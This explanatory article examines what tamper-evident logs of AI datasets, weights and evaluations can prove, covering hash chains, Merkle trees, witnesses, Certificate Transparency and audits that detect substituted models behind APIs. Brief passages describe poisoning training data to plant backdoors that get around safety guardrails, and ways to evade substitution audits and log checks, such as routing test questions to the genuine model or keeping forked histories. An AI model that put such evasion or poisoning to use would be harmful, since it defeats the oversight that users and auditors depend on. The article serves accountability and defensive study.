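# What tamper-evident logs of AI training and deployment can and cannot guarantee

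## What is a tamper-evident log, and what would one record about an AI system?

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets readers detect whether someone has changed or deleted an earlier entry, though it does not stop anyone from doing so. Web browsers already rely on such logs to help check the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed them for AI. An AI log would record which data trained a model, which weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) a company deployed, and what safety evaluations found.

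Suppose a developer trains a language model to draft visit notes for doctors. In March it logs a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the training dataset. In April it logs the hash of the weights it trained on that dataset. In May it logs a score of 96 out of 100 on a safety evaluation, which tests whether the drafts keep the follow-up steps a patient needs. In September a hospital receives the model. It computes the hash of the weights file, finds that it matches the April entry, reads the score and starts using the model.

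The hospital has good grounds to believe that it holds the file the developer logged in April, and that the figure of 96 has not changed since May. It has much weaker grounds to believe that the 96 accurately reflects this model's performance. The developer might have tested a different version, or tested this one five times and logged only the best result. It might also have trained the model on a different dataset from the one it hashed in March.

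### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) compares a hash to a fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes.

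A digital signature shows that a statement was signed with a particular secret key. The developer holds that key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Any change to the statement invalidates the signature, as Microsoft notes in the documentation for its log service. But a signature alone doesn't stop the developer from throwing away an awkward signed statement and signing a better one. If the awkward statement is already in a log, the developer can still add the better one, but readers will see both.

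A commitment is a published value that fixes some data now and lets the owner reveal the data later for checking. The hash of the training dataset is one example. The developer keeps the patient records private, and an auditor who gains access two years later can hash the files and compare the result with March's entry. A plain hash doesn't hide short or predictable data, because anyone can hash the possible values and look for a match. For instance, they could find a hashed test score by hashing all the numbers from 0 to 100. To prevent this, the owner can mix in a long random number and keep it secret until the reveal. The system that Chen and colleagues built replaces each person's identifier with its plain hash, so someone with a list of the possible identifiers could recover the originals.

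### Who does what

The writer is the party whose claim goes into the log, here the developer. An outside evaluator that logged its own test results would also be a writer. The log operator stores the entries and publishes proofs about them. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in June 2026, compares the operator's work to a notary's. The operator checks the writer's signature, applies any admission rules it has announced, records the statement and returns a receipt. It can do all this without reading the statement, which the writer may even encrypt, so it need not learn that the entry contains a score of 96.

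A witness countersigns the log's state so that the operator cannot show one version to the hospital and another to a regulator. Before signing, the witness checks that the log still contains everything it contained last time. It does not evaluate the content of the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that a witness to a log of firmware (the software built into a device) could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Monitors read the log and look for entries that should not be there, so they need to know the subject. The developer might monitor the log for entries that an impostor made in its name. The hospital is the relying party, meaning it acts on the information in an entry.

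### Four things a reader may want

| Property | Meaning | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The entry has not changed since the writer made it | The developer logged 96 in May, and the entry still reads 96 |
| Authenticity | The entry comes from the party it names | The developer made the entry, and no impostor did |
| Accuracy | What the entry states was true when the writer made it | The model did score 96 |
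| Completeness | Every event that ought to be in the log is in it | The log holds every run of the evaluation, including the bad ones |

The log mechanism provides integrity, and signatures provide authenticity if the developer has kept its key secret. Accuracy and completeness require other evidence, such as a second party repeating the test or independent information about how many tests were run.

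Archivists made a similar distinction, between reliable and authentic records, long before computers. *Blockchain and Distributed Ledgers as Trusted Recordkeeping Systems* (Lemieux, 2017) traces it to diplomatics, the formal study of documents, which developed in seventeenth-century Europe because people kept producing dubious medieval charters as evidence of their rights. *Reliability and Authenticity* (Duranti, 1995) gives the modern definitions. A record is reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it is about, just as a reliable certificate of citizenship can stand for the fact that someone is a citizen. It is authentic when it is the document it is presented as and nobody has manipulated or replaced it since it was made.

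On this account, reliability depends entirely on whether a record has all the parts it should have and how strictly rules governed its making. Proving a record authentic doesn't make it more reliable. Duranti writes that an electronic message whose making nobody controlled "does not become reliable when electronically sealed or time stamped", and the same could be said of an AI log. She complained that organisations were spending their effort on seals and timestamps while the records themselves got sloppier. As a remedy, she proposed a set form for each type of record, step-by-step rules for making it and somebody responsible for it.

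Duranti's "authenticity" covers two of the four properties, integrity and authenticity. Her "reliability" is a judgement about how somebody made a record. It gives a reason to expect accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, since a careful laboratory can still report a wrong number. Archivists also use "completeness" more narrowly, to mean that a single record has all its required parts, such as the date and signature on a contract. Every record in a log could be complete in that sense even if the record of a failed test were missing.

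Victoria Lemieux applied these ideas to blockchains, which are tamper-evident logs copied across many computers. In *Trusting records* (2016), she assessed a proposed blockchain land registry in a developing country. She concluded that the technology could help with the integrity of information in the near term but did not guarantee that the information was reliable. She explained why in a 2017 paper. The chain often holds only hashes of records from an ordinary registry system, and it does not affect how officials produce those records. An erroneous or unauthorised entry in the registry therefore passes into the chain and is preserved there. Lemieux called this analysis preliminary because it dealt with a generic design and not a specific system, but the reasoning applies directly to an AI log that stores hashes from a developer's own training system.

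### What an AI log would contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) gives a detailed framework for what to log, from the collection of a model's first data through its everyday use.

| Stage | Event | What the entry would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | A dataset enters use | Sources, method of collection, licences and restrictions, rules for filtering and removing duplicates, version |
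| Pretraining | A training run produces weights for release | Model family and version, settings sufficient to repeat the run, the evaluations that justified release |
| Choice of base model | A team picks an existing model to build on | Exact release, where the team got it, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, responsible owner |
| Adaptation | Further training, or a change of configuration | Dataset version and the approval for its use, code version, settings, hash of the new weights; or the new versions of prompts, tools and safety rules |
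| Evaluation | A test finishes | Results, the data or scenarios behind them, limitations known at sign-off |
| Release | Someone authorises deployment | Who, for what scope, with what conditions or waivers |
| Deployment | A version goes live | Where and when, prompts and output settings, safeguards, who can alter the system or roll it back, whether it is a pilot |
| Operation | Use, incidents, updates | Hashes or redacted summaries of requests and responses; who handled an incident, on what evidence, with what decision |

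Software would produce most of these entries automatically, except those that record decisions. Ojewale and colleagues stress decision entries because existing experiment-tracking tools capture settings and scores but often omit who approved a change and why. A decision entry might record an approval, a waiver of a standard control, or a formal statement that the data licences are in order. It would include the name of the person responsible, the reasons, the models or datasets the decision applies to, any limits (on user groups or countries, for example), and the supporting documents.

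All entries have the same basic fields: an identifier, a time, the system and actor involved, the type of event, and labels for the model, dataset and deployment. Free-form details come next, followed by the hashes that link the entry to the previous one. The shared labels let an investigator find every entry about one model and read them in order. A sector could add its own requirements, for instance that an approval must precede any deployment entry.

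The signature field is optional, however. Without a signature, the actor field is only a name that a person typed or a program filled in, so the log has integrity but not authenticity. The content hash of a dataset is also optional in the framework's sample software, and an entry without one names the dataset but doesn't identify its exact contents.

The developer's three entries correspond to a registered dataset, a set of saved weights and an evaluation, but under this framework each would contain much more information. Besides the score of 96, the hospital would learn from May's entry which cases the test covered and what weaknesses the developer knew about when it signed off.

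Other proposals would record similar contents but differ on who writes the entries. Developers usually describe their models in model cards, which they write themselves. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) object in *AIBoMGen* that these remain "self-declared statements". In their prototype, a neutral platform runs the training and writes the entry. It hashes the datasets, base model and outputs, and records the settings and software environment. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, focus on links, signing each item and tying it to the items it came from, so that someone can trace a running system back through its weights to its code and data. They caution that "trusted", in their usage, does not have to mean "secure".

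### The case for keeping one

Proponents of tamper-evident logs complain that after something goes wrong, an organisation often cannot work out what it was running. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system in which an assistant called NoteAssist drafts visit notes. Some months after its introduction, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups to abnormal test results, and in many of the cases the doctor had used NoteAssist. The investigators need to know which version was active, which prompt templates it used and when they changed, how often doctors accepted drafts with little editing, and who approved expanding its use beyond the first small group. In many current deployments, the answers are scattered across vendor documents, configuration settings, tracking tools and email.

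With an audit trail, the investigators could filter by deployment and see when someone changed a template, whether the safeguard for mandatory sections was on, and when anyone last checked the notes for missing items. The trail would show the order of events but not that one caused another, and somebody would still have to go through the patients' charts.

*AuditWeave* (2026) applies the same argument to individual conclusions that an auditor or insurer reaches with a model's help. It aims to recover the chain of source documents, retrievals, transformations and model outputs behind each conclusion. It argues that existing monitoring products serve the engineers who run a system and care about its speed and cost.

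Sabotage is another reason to keep such logs. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) warns that attackers could swap a model's weights for doctored ones or add poisoned examples to its training data. Operators can catch a swap by regularly comparing the hash of the weights in service with a reference hash. This is much harder during training, when the weights change so often that no stable reference exists. A log of every change to the data would help investigators find the step that introduced the poisoned examples.

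An ordinary log would be enough for most of this if everyone trusted its keeper. After an injury or a lawsuit they may not, because the company that keeps the log may also have the most to gain from altering it. Chen and colleagues observe that people can remove, edit or regenerate unprotected logs after training without leaving a trace. They propose computing one hash that summarises each batch of entries and publishing these hashes at intervals on a public blockchain, which they liken to a public notary. Anyone who holds an entry and a short proof can then check the entry without trusting the developer. They describe the result as evidence that nobody can deny, which is accurate if they mean that the developer made the entry but overstated if they mean that its content is true. This also protects an honest developer. If a patient comes to harm in October, the developer can show that it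 did not invent the score of 96 afterwards.

Proponents also address practicality and secrecy. The sample software can be added to an ordinary training script with a few lines of code, though Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to generate millions of records, which will need tools to summarise them. A vendor that will not show a hospital its internal log can publish a signed pointer to an entry, along with a few non-sensitive fields, so that an auditor can later confirm the link. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

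The most ambitious claim made for these logs is that they encourage honesty. Birkholz and colleagues want to ensure that the makers of authoritative statements cannot "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". They accept that a log cannot stop a writer from lying, but argue that it holds writers to account and so gives reputable ones a reason to check their statements before signing. This indirect effect on accuracy seems plausible, because a signed falsehood in a permanent record is a serious liability, but Ojewale and colleagues still list the effect of audit records on behaviour among the things that field experiments could test. Deterrence also depends on somebody finding the falsehood. An outsider who doubted the score of 96 could use the log to prove that the developer had claimed it, but would need other evidence to prove that it was wrong.

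## How does a log expose a changed or deleted entry?

The software behind a tamper-evident log computes one short value from all the entries, and changing any entry changes that value. A reader who kept the value from June can check in October whether June's entries have changed. Hash chains and Merkle trees are the two common ways to compute the value.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the developer of the visit-note model has made four entries by June: the hash of the dataset, the hash of the weights, the score of 96 and an approval to release the model. The software hashes entry 1 and copies the result into entry 2. It then hashes entry 2, including that result, and copies the new hash into entry 3. It does the same with entry 3 and entry 4, so the hash of entry 4 depends on the contents of all four entries.

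If someone changes the 96 to 99 in October, entry 3 gets a new hash, which no longer matches the copy in entry 4. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. Deleting entry 3, or swapping it with its neighbour, also leaves a hash that doesn't match.

But a forger who controls the whole file can also replace the copy in entry 4, then the one in entry 5, and so on to the end. The chain is then consistent again, with the forged score of 99 in it. Only someone who kept a hash that the original chain produced in May or later can detect the change. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

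The idea comes from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which sought a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. An inventor would send the hash of her document to a time-stamping service. The service would return a signed certificate that gave the time and included details of the previous client's request. It would also tell her who the next client was. Anyone who doubted her certificate could call that client, whose own certificate had to contain her hash, and then the client after that. The service could not insert a back-dated document, because other clients already held the certificates on either side. The remaining way to cheat was to fabricate a chain long enough "to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

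The company Surety has used the method since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 holding a copy of the New York Times with the chain's current hash printed in it. To rewrite the chain convincingly, a forger would also have to alter the copies in every library that keeps the newspaper.

### Merkle trees

Chains are slow to check because a reader who wants to confirm entry 3 against the latest hash has to work through every later entry. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used for a directory of encryption keys. Their method combines each pair of hashes into one new hash and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains.

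By September the developer's log has eight entries. The software hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes the results in pairs:

```
                  root
               /        \
          h1234          h5678
          /   \          /   \
        h12   h34      h56   h78
        / \   / \      / \   / \
       h1 h2 h3 h4    h5 h6 h7 h8
```

Here h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, h1234 is the hash of h12 and h34, and the root is the hash of h1234 and h5678. The log operator signs the root and publishes it.

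The hospital now wants to know whether entry 3, the score of 96, is in the log. It has the entry and the root. The operator sends it three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, which together are called an inclusion proof. The hospital's software does the rest:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the published root.

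If the two match, the tree contains entry 3 exactly as the hospital has it. If the tree had contained a score of 91 instead, the operator would have needed to find other hashes that led from 96 to the same root, which nobody can practically do. The hospital can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. Suppose an auditor recorded the root, h1234, in June, when the log had four entries. In September, when the log has eight, the operator sends the auditor the hash h5678. The auditor hashes June's root with it and compares the result with September's root. A match means that the left half of the new tree is the old tree, so the first four entries are the same and in the same order. If anyone had changed or deleted one of them, the left half would have a different hash, and no value of h5678 would produce a match.

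Four and eight are convenient numbers because both are powers of two. In other cases the operator must send a few more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the later of two standards for logs of website certificates, gives an example in which checking a log's growth from three entries to seven takes four hashes. The standard also puts one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could pass off two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

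Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of about a million (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes. For a billion entries, it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a tree-based log of 80 million events and needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in it. They estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

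They also explained why a reader needs both kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a particular root, but an operator could sign a new root each day for a completely different log. A consistency proof between two roots shows that the later log begins with every entry from the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

### What the proofs depend on

All of this fails if people learn to make two different files with the same hash. A developer could then prepare an honest entry and a false one with the same hash, log the honest one, and later substitute the false one. Hash functions weaken with age, so Bayer and colleagues proposed that the owner use a newer function to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together before the old function fails. Haber and Stornetta had originally suggested renewing only the certificate. This was a mistake because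 the certificate no longer identifies a single document once two files can share a hash. Operators of certificate logs instead freeze the old log and start a new one.

Signing keys must also stay secret. Someone who stole the developer's key could make entries in the developer's name, and someone who stole the operator's key could sign a false root.

Someone must also keep an earlier root and compare it with the new one. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing," and they assume at least one incorruptible auditor. If an operator knows that nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry undetected, whatever the log's structure.

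Until the operator publishes a root that covers an entry, outsiders have nothing to check that entry against. An operator that publishes a root on the first of each month can rewrite anything it has logged since then and still produce valid proofs. Publishing more often shortens this period but does not eliminate it.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, addresses a related problem, in which an intruder takes over the computer that keeps the log. In their design, the computer protects each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to make the next one, and erases the old key. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key and can recompute the rest. An intruder who takes over in June finds June's key but can't work backwards to May's, so he can delete May's entries but can't replace them with convincing fakes. After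 the takeover, however, the computer "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write".

This protects an honest developer against an intruder, but it does much less for a hospital that suspects the developer, because the developer could have kept a copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest from the first day, which seems closer to the situation after an injury or a lawsuit.

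Even a perfect log provides limited evidence of when a file was made. Haber and Stornetta warned that a time-stamp is evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. An entry made in March shows that a dataset existed by March, but the developer might have assembled it three years earlier. To show that a file is no older than a certain date, its maker has to include something in it that nobody could have predicted before that date. Bayer and colleagues pointed out that both the time-stamp and the unpredictable content are needed to establish the latest and earliest dates a document could have been made.

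### When readers see different histories

An operator could keep two logs and show the hospital one in which entry 3 is a score of 96, and a regulator another in which it is 91. Each log has its own root and its own valid proofs, so neither reader will notice the difference unless they compare roots. Engineers call this a split view.

Laurie and colleagues' standard did not address the problem of a log showing different roots to different readers, and they concluded that readers had to treat each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is for readers to pass roots to each other, which engineers call gossip. Another is to publish the root where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper or on a public blockchain. A third is to use witnesses, which has the advantage that readers can check their signatures without contacting anyone.

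Under *tlog witness*, an open specification for witnesses, the operator sends the witness the new root, the number of entries and a consistency proof each time the log grows. The witness checks the proof against the last root it verified for that log. If the proof is valid, the witness adds the time, signs and returns the signature. The specification requires it to store only the latest root for each log, so a single witness can serve many logs with little storage.

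Once a witness has signed the version with 96, the operator with two logs can't give that witness a valid consistency proof for the version with 91, and must find other witnesses to sign the second version. Readers can prevent this by requiring several signatures, as the companion specification *tlog cosignature* recommends. If the hospital and the regulator both require signatures from three of the same five witnesses, any two sets of three overlap, so at least one witness would have to sign both versions.

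The protection disappears if the two readers rely on entirely separate groups of witnesses. Readers also learn little from a witness's first signature on a log, because the witness has no earlier root to compare with the new one. Each later signature means that this witness has seen one consistent history, but another could still exist.

Haber and Stornetta described a forerunner of this in 1991. In their alternative scheme, a pseudorandom calculation on the document's hash determined which other users had to sign it, so a cheat couldn't choose the signers. If one user in ten were dishonest and ten had to sign, the cheat would need about ten billion attempts, on average, to draw ten dishonest signers.

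Witnessing is still fairly new in practice. Transparency.dev reports that an early network called OmniWitness covered logs for Android software, firmware, and packages in the Go programming language, among others. It lists its own test witnesses as running and a production witness as still in preparation.

### Certificate Transparency and the Fina certificates

The largest deployment of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Certification authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts those from any authority on its list. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers developed the logs in response to that attack.

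The Internet Engineering Task Force published the system as RFC 6962 and later formally replaced it with RFC 9162, by Laurie and colleagues, but adoption has been slower. In April 2026, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda published *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a count of which logs certificate authorities were using. It showed that Google's authority was still using RFC 6962 logs.

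An authority sends each new certificate to several logs. The operators reply with signed promises to add it within a fixed time, and many browsers refuse a certificate that doesn't come with promises from at least two logs. (Valsorda notes that newer logs modelled on this system go further and have the user's software check an actual inclusion proof.) Each operator checks that the certificate comes from an authority it accepts, but not whether the site's owner asked for it. Laurie and colleagues leave that to the owners, who can search the logs for certificates in their names.

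A case from 2025 shows how this can go wrong. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the timeline:

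| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| September 2024 to July 2025 | Fina issues ten more |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the twelfth |
| 1 September 2025 | Someone posts about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum |
| 2 and 3 September 2025 | Two people report them to Cloudflare, whose staff misjudge both reports |
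| 3 September 2025 | Cloudflare sees a message on a public mailing list and declares an incident about an hour later |
| 4 September 2025 | Fina revokes the last certificates |

More than eighteen months passed between the first certificate and the first public report. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes, but one issued in May 2025 stayed valid for over three months. Fina said that it had been testing its systems and that someone had entered the wrong address. It also told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse one, an attacker would have needed its key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did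 not.

The cryptography worked throughout, and the logs preserved the false certificates along with the genuine ones, but nobody acted until someone checked the logs. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to check, since it operates its own logs and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about such certificates. However, its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own domains, because it lacked good filters and had far more alerts than its staff could review by hand.

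Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be in a log. Fina could have left the certificates out, and devices that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

Monitoring an AI log for false claims would probably be harder than monitoring certificate logs, the job at which Cloudflare failed. A site owner knows which certificates it asked for, so it can recognise a false one, but a hospital that reads a score of 96 in an AI log has nothing similar to compare it with.

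### What recent AI designs cost, and what their tests covered

Recent designs for AI systems use the same techniques, and they run quickly. *AuditWeave*, the evidence log for auditors, takes 22 microseconds to record an event in a hash chain and about 1.2 seconds to check a chain of 100,000 events. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, reports 28 microseconds, including a signature, for a system designed for settings such as clinical trials. Kao makes all records the same size so that an outsider can't guess from a record's length that it concerns, say, a medical image.

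*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) logs the actions of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Its full design combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and roots published on a blockchain. It took a median of 48 microseconds to log each event, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272. These figures come from different machines and mostly from artificial workloads, so they don't show which design is fastest. They suggest that logging speed is not an obstacle, because a single model step usually takes tens of milliseconds or more.

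Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a root after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed typical fees. Publishing after every 1,000 events would cut the $2.30 to 23 cents, but at one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 17 minutes of entries. They think a blockchain is worth the expense mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed in advance on whose log to trust.

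They also tested which parts of the design catch which kinds of tampering. They made each kind of change at ten places in a log of 10,000 events:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published roots as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking into two histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

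The chain failed to detect an edit or deletion only when it affected the last entry in the log, because no later entry holds that entry's hash. The bottom row, on forked logs, is more important. Each branch of a fork is valid by itself, so the software detected the fork only when it could compare the second branch with roots already published from the first.

*AuditWeave* tested its software in 2,000 random trials of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events. The software detected every change, as expected from the mathematics, and the paper presents the trials as a check that the program works as designed. In these trials, the tamperer did not recompute the chain after making a change. *AuditWeave* acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, and it leaves the remedy, publishing the latest hash elsewhere, to future work.

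Kao offers mathematical proofs instead of tamper tests. One of them, called "non-equivocation", shows that two different sequences of records can't practically produce the same final hash. The proof does not rule out an operator keeping two histories, signing the final hash of each, and showing different hashes to different readers.

Neither set of tamper tests included an event that was false when the software recorded it. *AuditWeave* assumes honest recording, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody can trust what a computer logs after an attacker has taken full control of it. They also exclude actions that never reach the recorder. A developer that logged an invented score of 96 and never changed the entry would pass all of these tests.

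## How can an entry be false when it is first written?

A developer can log a false entry without inventing anything. It might copy the wrong licence from a website, list one model as in service while running another, or test a model on questions from its training data. The hash in each entry would still be correct, because a hash only identifies a file and these errors are about things outside the file.

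### Datasets

The March entry in the visit-note example fixes the bytes of the training dataset, but the bytes don't show whether the patients agreed to this use of their records, what licence covers the data, how the developer obtained it, or whether somebody planted harmful examples in it. The developer can add these details next to the hash and sign them, but they will be wrong if the developer's information is wrong.

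Licence information has often been unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt a model after its initial training. For each dataset, the auditors gathered the licences reported in its paper, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and on Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, because a licence posted beside a dataset may cover only the code.

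More than 70% of the datasets on these sites had no specified licence, and the error rate was above 50%. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences the team analysed were in a different category of use from the one the dataset's authors had chosen, often a more permissive one. A company could therefore find a dataset marked for commercial use when its authors had allowed only academic use. The team's search cut the share of datasets with no specified licence from 72% to 30%. A developer using one of the remaining 30% would have had no licence to log.

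Much of this was probably carelessness. People combine and repackage datasets, and a label can change or disappear each time. But even a faithfully copied label can be wrong, because an author can't license work that someone else owns. Mahari and colleagues observe that most developers seem to assume they alone own the datasets they release, even though many datasets draw on other people's work. Licences can also change after release while the file and its hash stay the same, so an entry that was accurate in March may mislead a reader in September.

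These figures describe the sites in 2023. Two designs from 2025 tie licence information more tightly to the data, but neither checks that it is correct. Safronov and colleagues include the licence, the source address and the time of access in each signed dataset record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) has the developer commit to the sources and licences and to quotas for the data used in each pass of training. A cryptographic proof then shows that the training kept to the quotas. If a record has the wrong licence label, the proof counts it in the wrong category and is still valid. Akgül and colleagues cite the 2023 audit and concede that verification of training "is hollow without credible claims" about the data.

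A court case about books shows that a developer's liability can depend on how it obtained its files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acquired 7 million unauthorised copies of books, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It also bought millions of printed books and scanned them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, from June 2025, notes that some books were in both groups. In it, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, but he sent the matter of the pirated library copies to trial. IPWatchdog (2025) quotes his view that later buying a copy of a stolen book "will not absolve" the company of liability.

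Anthropic settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books.

The case did not concern a tamper-evident log, and one would have settled little. If Anthropic had logged a hash of every file, its own scan of a novel would have had a different hash from a pirated copy, but neither hash would have shown which copy it had paid for. If it had bought an e-book identical to a file on a pirate site, the two hashes would have been the same. A reader of the log would have needed a dated purchase record for each book, because a later purchase did not excuse an earlier download.

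Poisoned data creates a different problem, because the developer may not know about it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or situation sets off. They also describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on these repositories, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails.

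If a developer hashes a dataset after someone has poisoned it, the hash covers the poisoned documents too. Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoning among the uses of their system, which works by comparing hashes. It can therefore detect poisoned documents added after the developer signed the record, but not those already there.

### Weights

April's entry is most useful to a customer who receives the weights file and can hash it, but many customers never receive the file. If the hospital sent its requests to the developer's servers and got drafts back, it could read the logged hash but would have no file to compare with it. April's entry would still be accurate, since the developer did train and hash that file. A later entry would be false if it named this hash as the version in service while the servers ran a different model.

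Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* why a provider might run a different model from the one it advertises. A smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantised one, which stores each weight with less precision and behaves almost the same. A provider may also redirect requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded, perhaps without meaning to cheat anyone. The customer sees only the returned text and sometimes the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word).

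Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect a substitution, including training a classifier to recognise a model's style. Earlier researchers had reported that such classifiers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues tried to separate four models from their own quantised versions, accuracy stayed at around 50%, which is no better than guessing.

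Asking models to identify themselves worked little better. They could give their family name and developer, but answered questions about their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also secretly instruct a model to claim to be a different one.

A third method compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from a trusted copy of the advertised model. The comparison counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and combines the averages into a single statistic:

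```
statistic = average agreement within the provider's answers
          + average agreement within the trusted answers
          - 2 x average agreement between the two sets
```

If both sets come from the same model, the statistic should be close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time. Cai and colleagues set the test to raise false alarms 5% of the time. For smaller models, it detected quantised versions less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, so it was often no more likely to flag a substitute than to flag the genuine model.

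Substitution is even harder to detect when the provider mixes models. It might send 90% of requests to the advertised model and 10% to a cheaper one. The statistic scales with the square of the substituted share, so replacing a tenth of the answers produces a hundredth of the signal that replacing all of them would. The provider could also look for well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

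Token probabilities give much stronger evidence, but four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't provide them. Their paper ends by discussing hardware that could attest to which model is running.

Detection has improved since then. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that ranks each of the provider's answers among answers from the genuine model. If the provider is honest, the ranks should be spread evenly. The paper evaluated the test on quantised and fine-tuned versions of the model as well as complete replacements.

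*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with the opposite risk, that a test will wrongly flag an honest provider. Providers can run the same model with different software and settings, which produce slightly different text. The method first adjusts for the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. It then counts the answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, and compares this count with the counts from legitimate set-ups. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services tested. It also detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents and took a few minutes of computing.

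This is cheap enough for a hospital, but the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to score the answers. Anyone can get one if the developer has published the weights. If the weights are secret, outsiders have nothing to compare the answers with, even if they have the logged hash.

A similar confusion arose in April 2025, when Meta released the weights of a Llama 4 model and advertised a high position on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that position, and Meta did not release it. Meta described the ranked version as experimental in its announcement, but a reader who missed that word would have credited the released model with another model's result.

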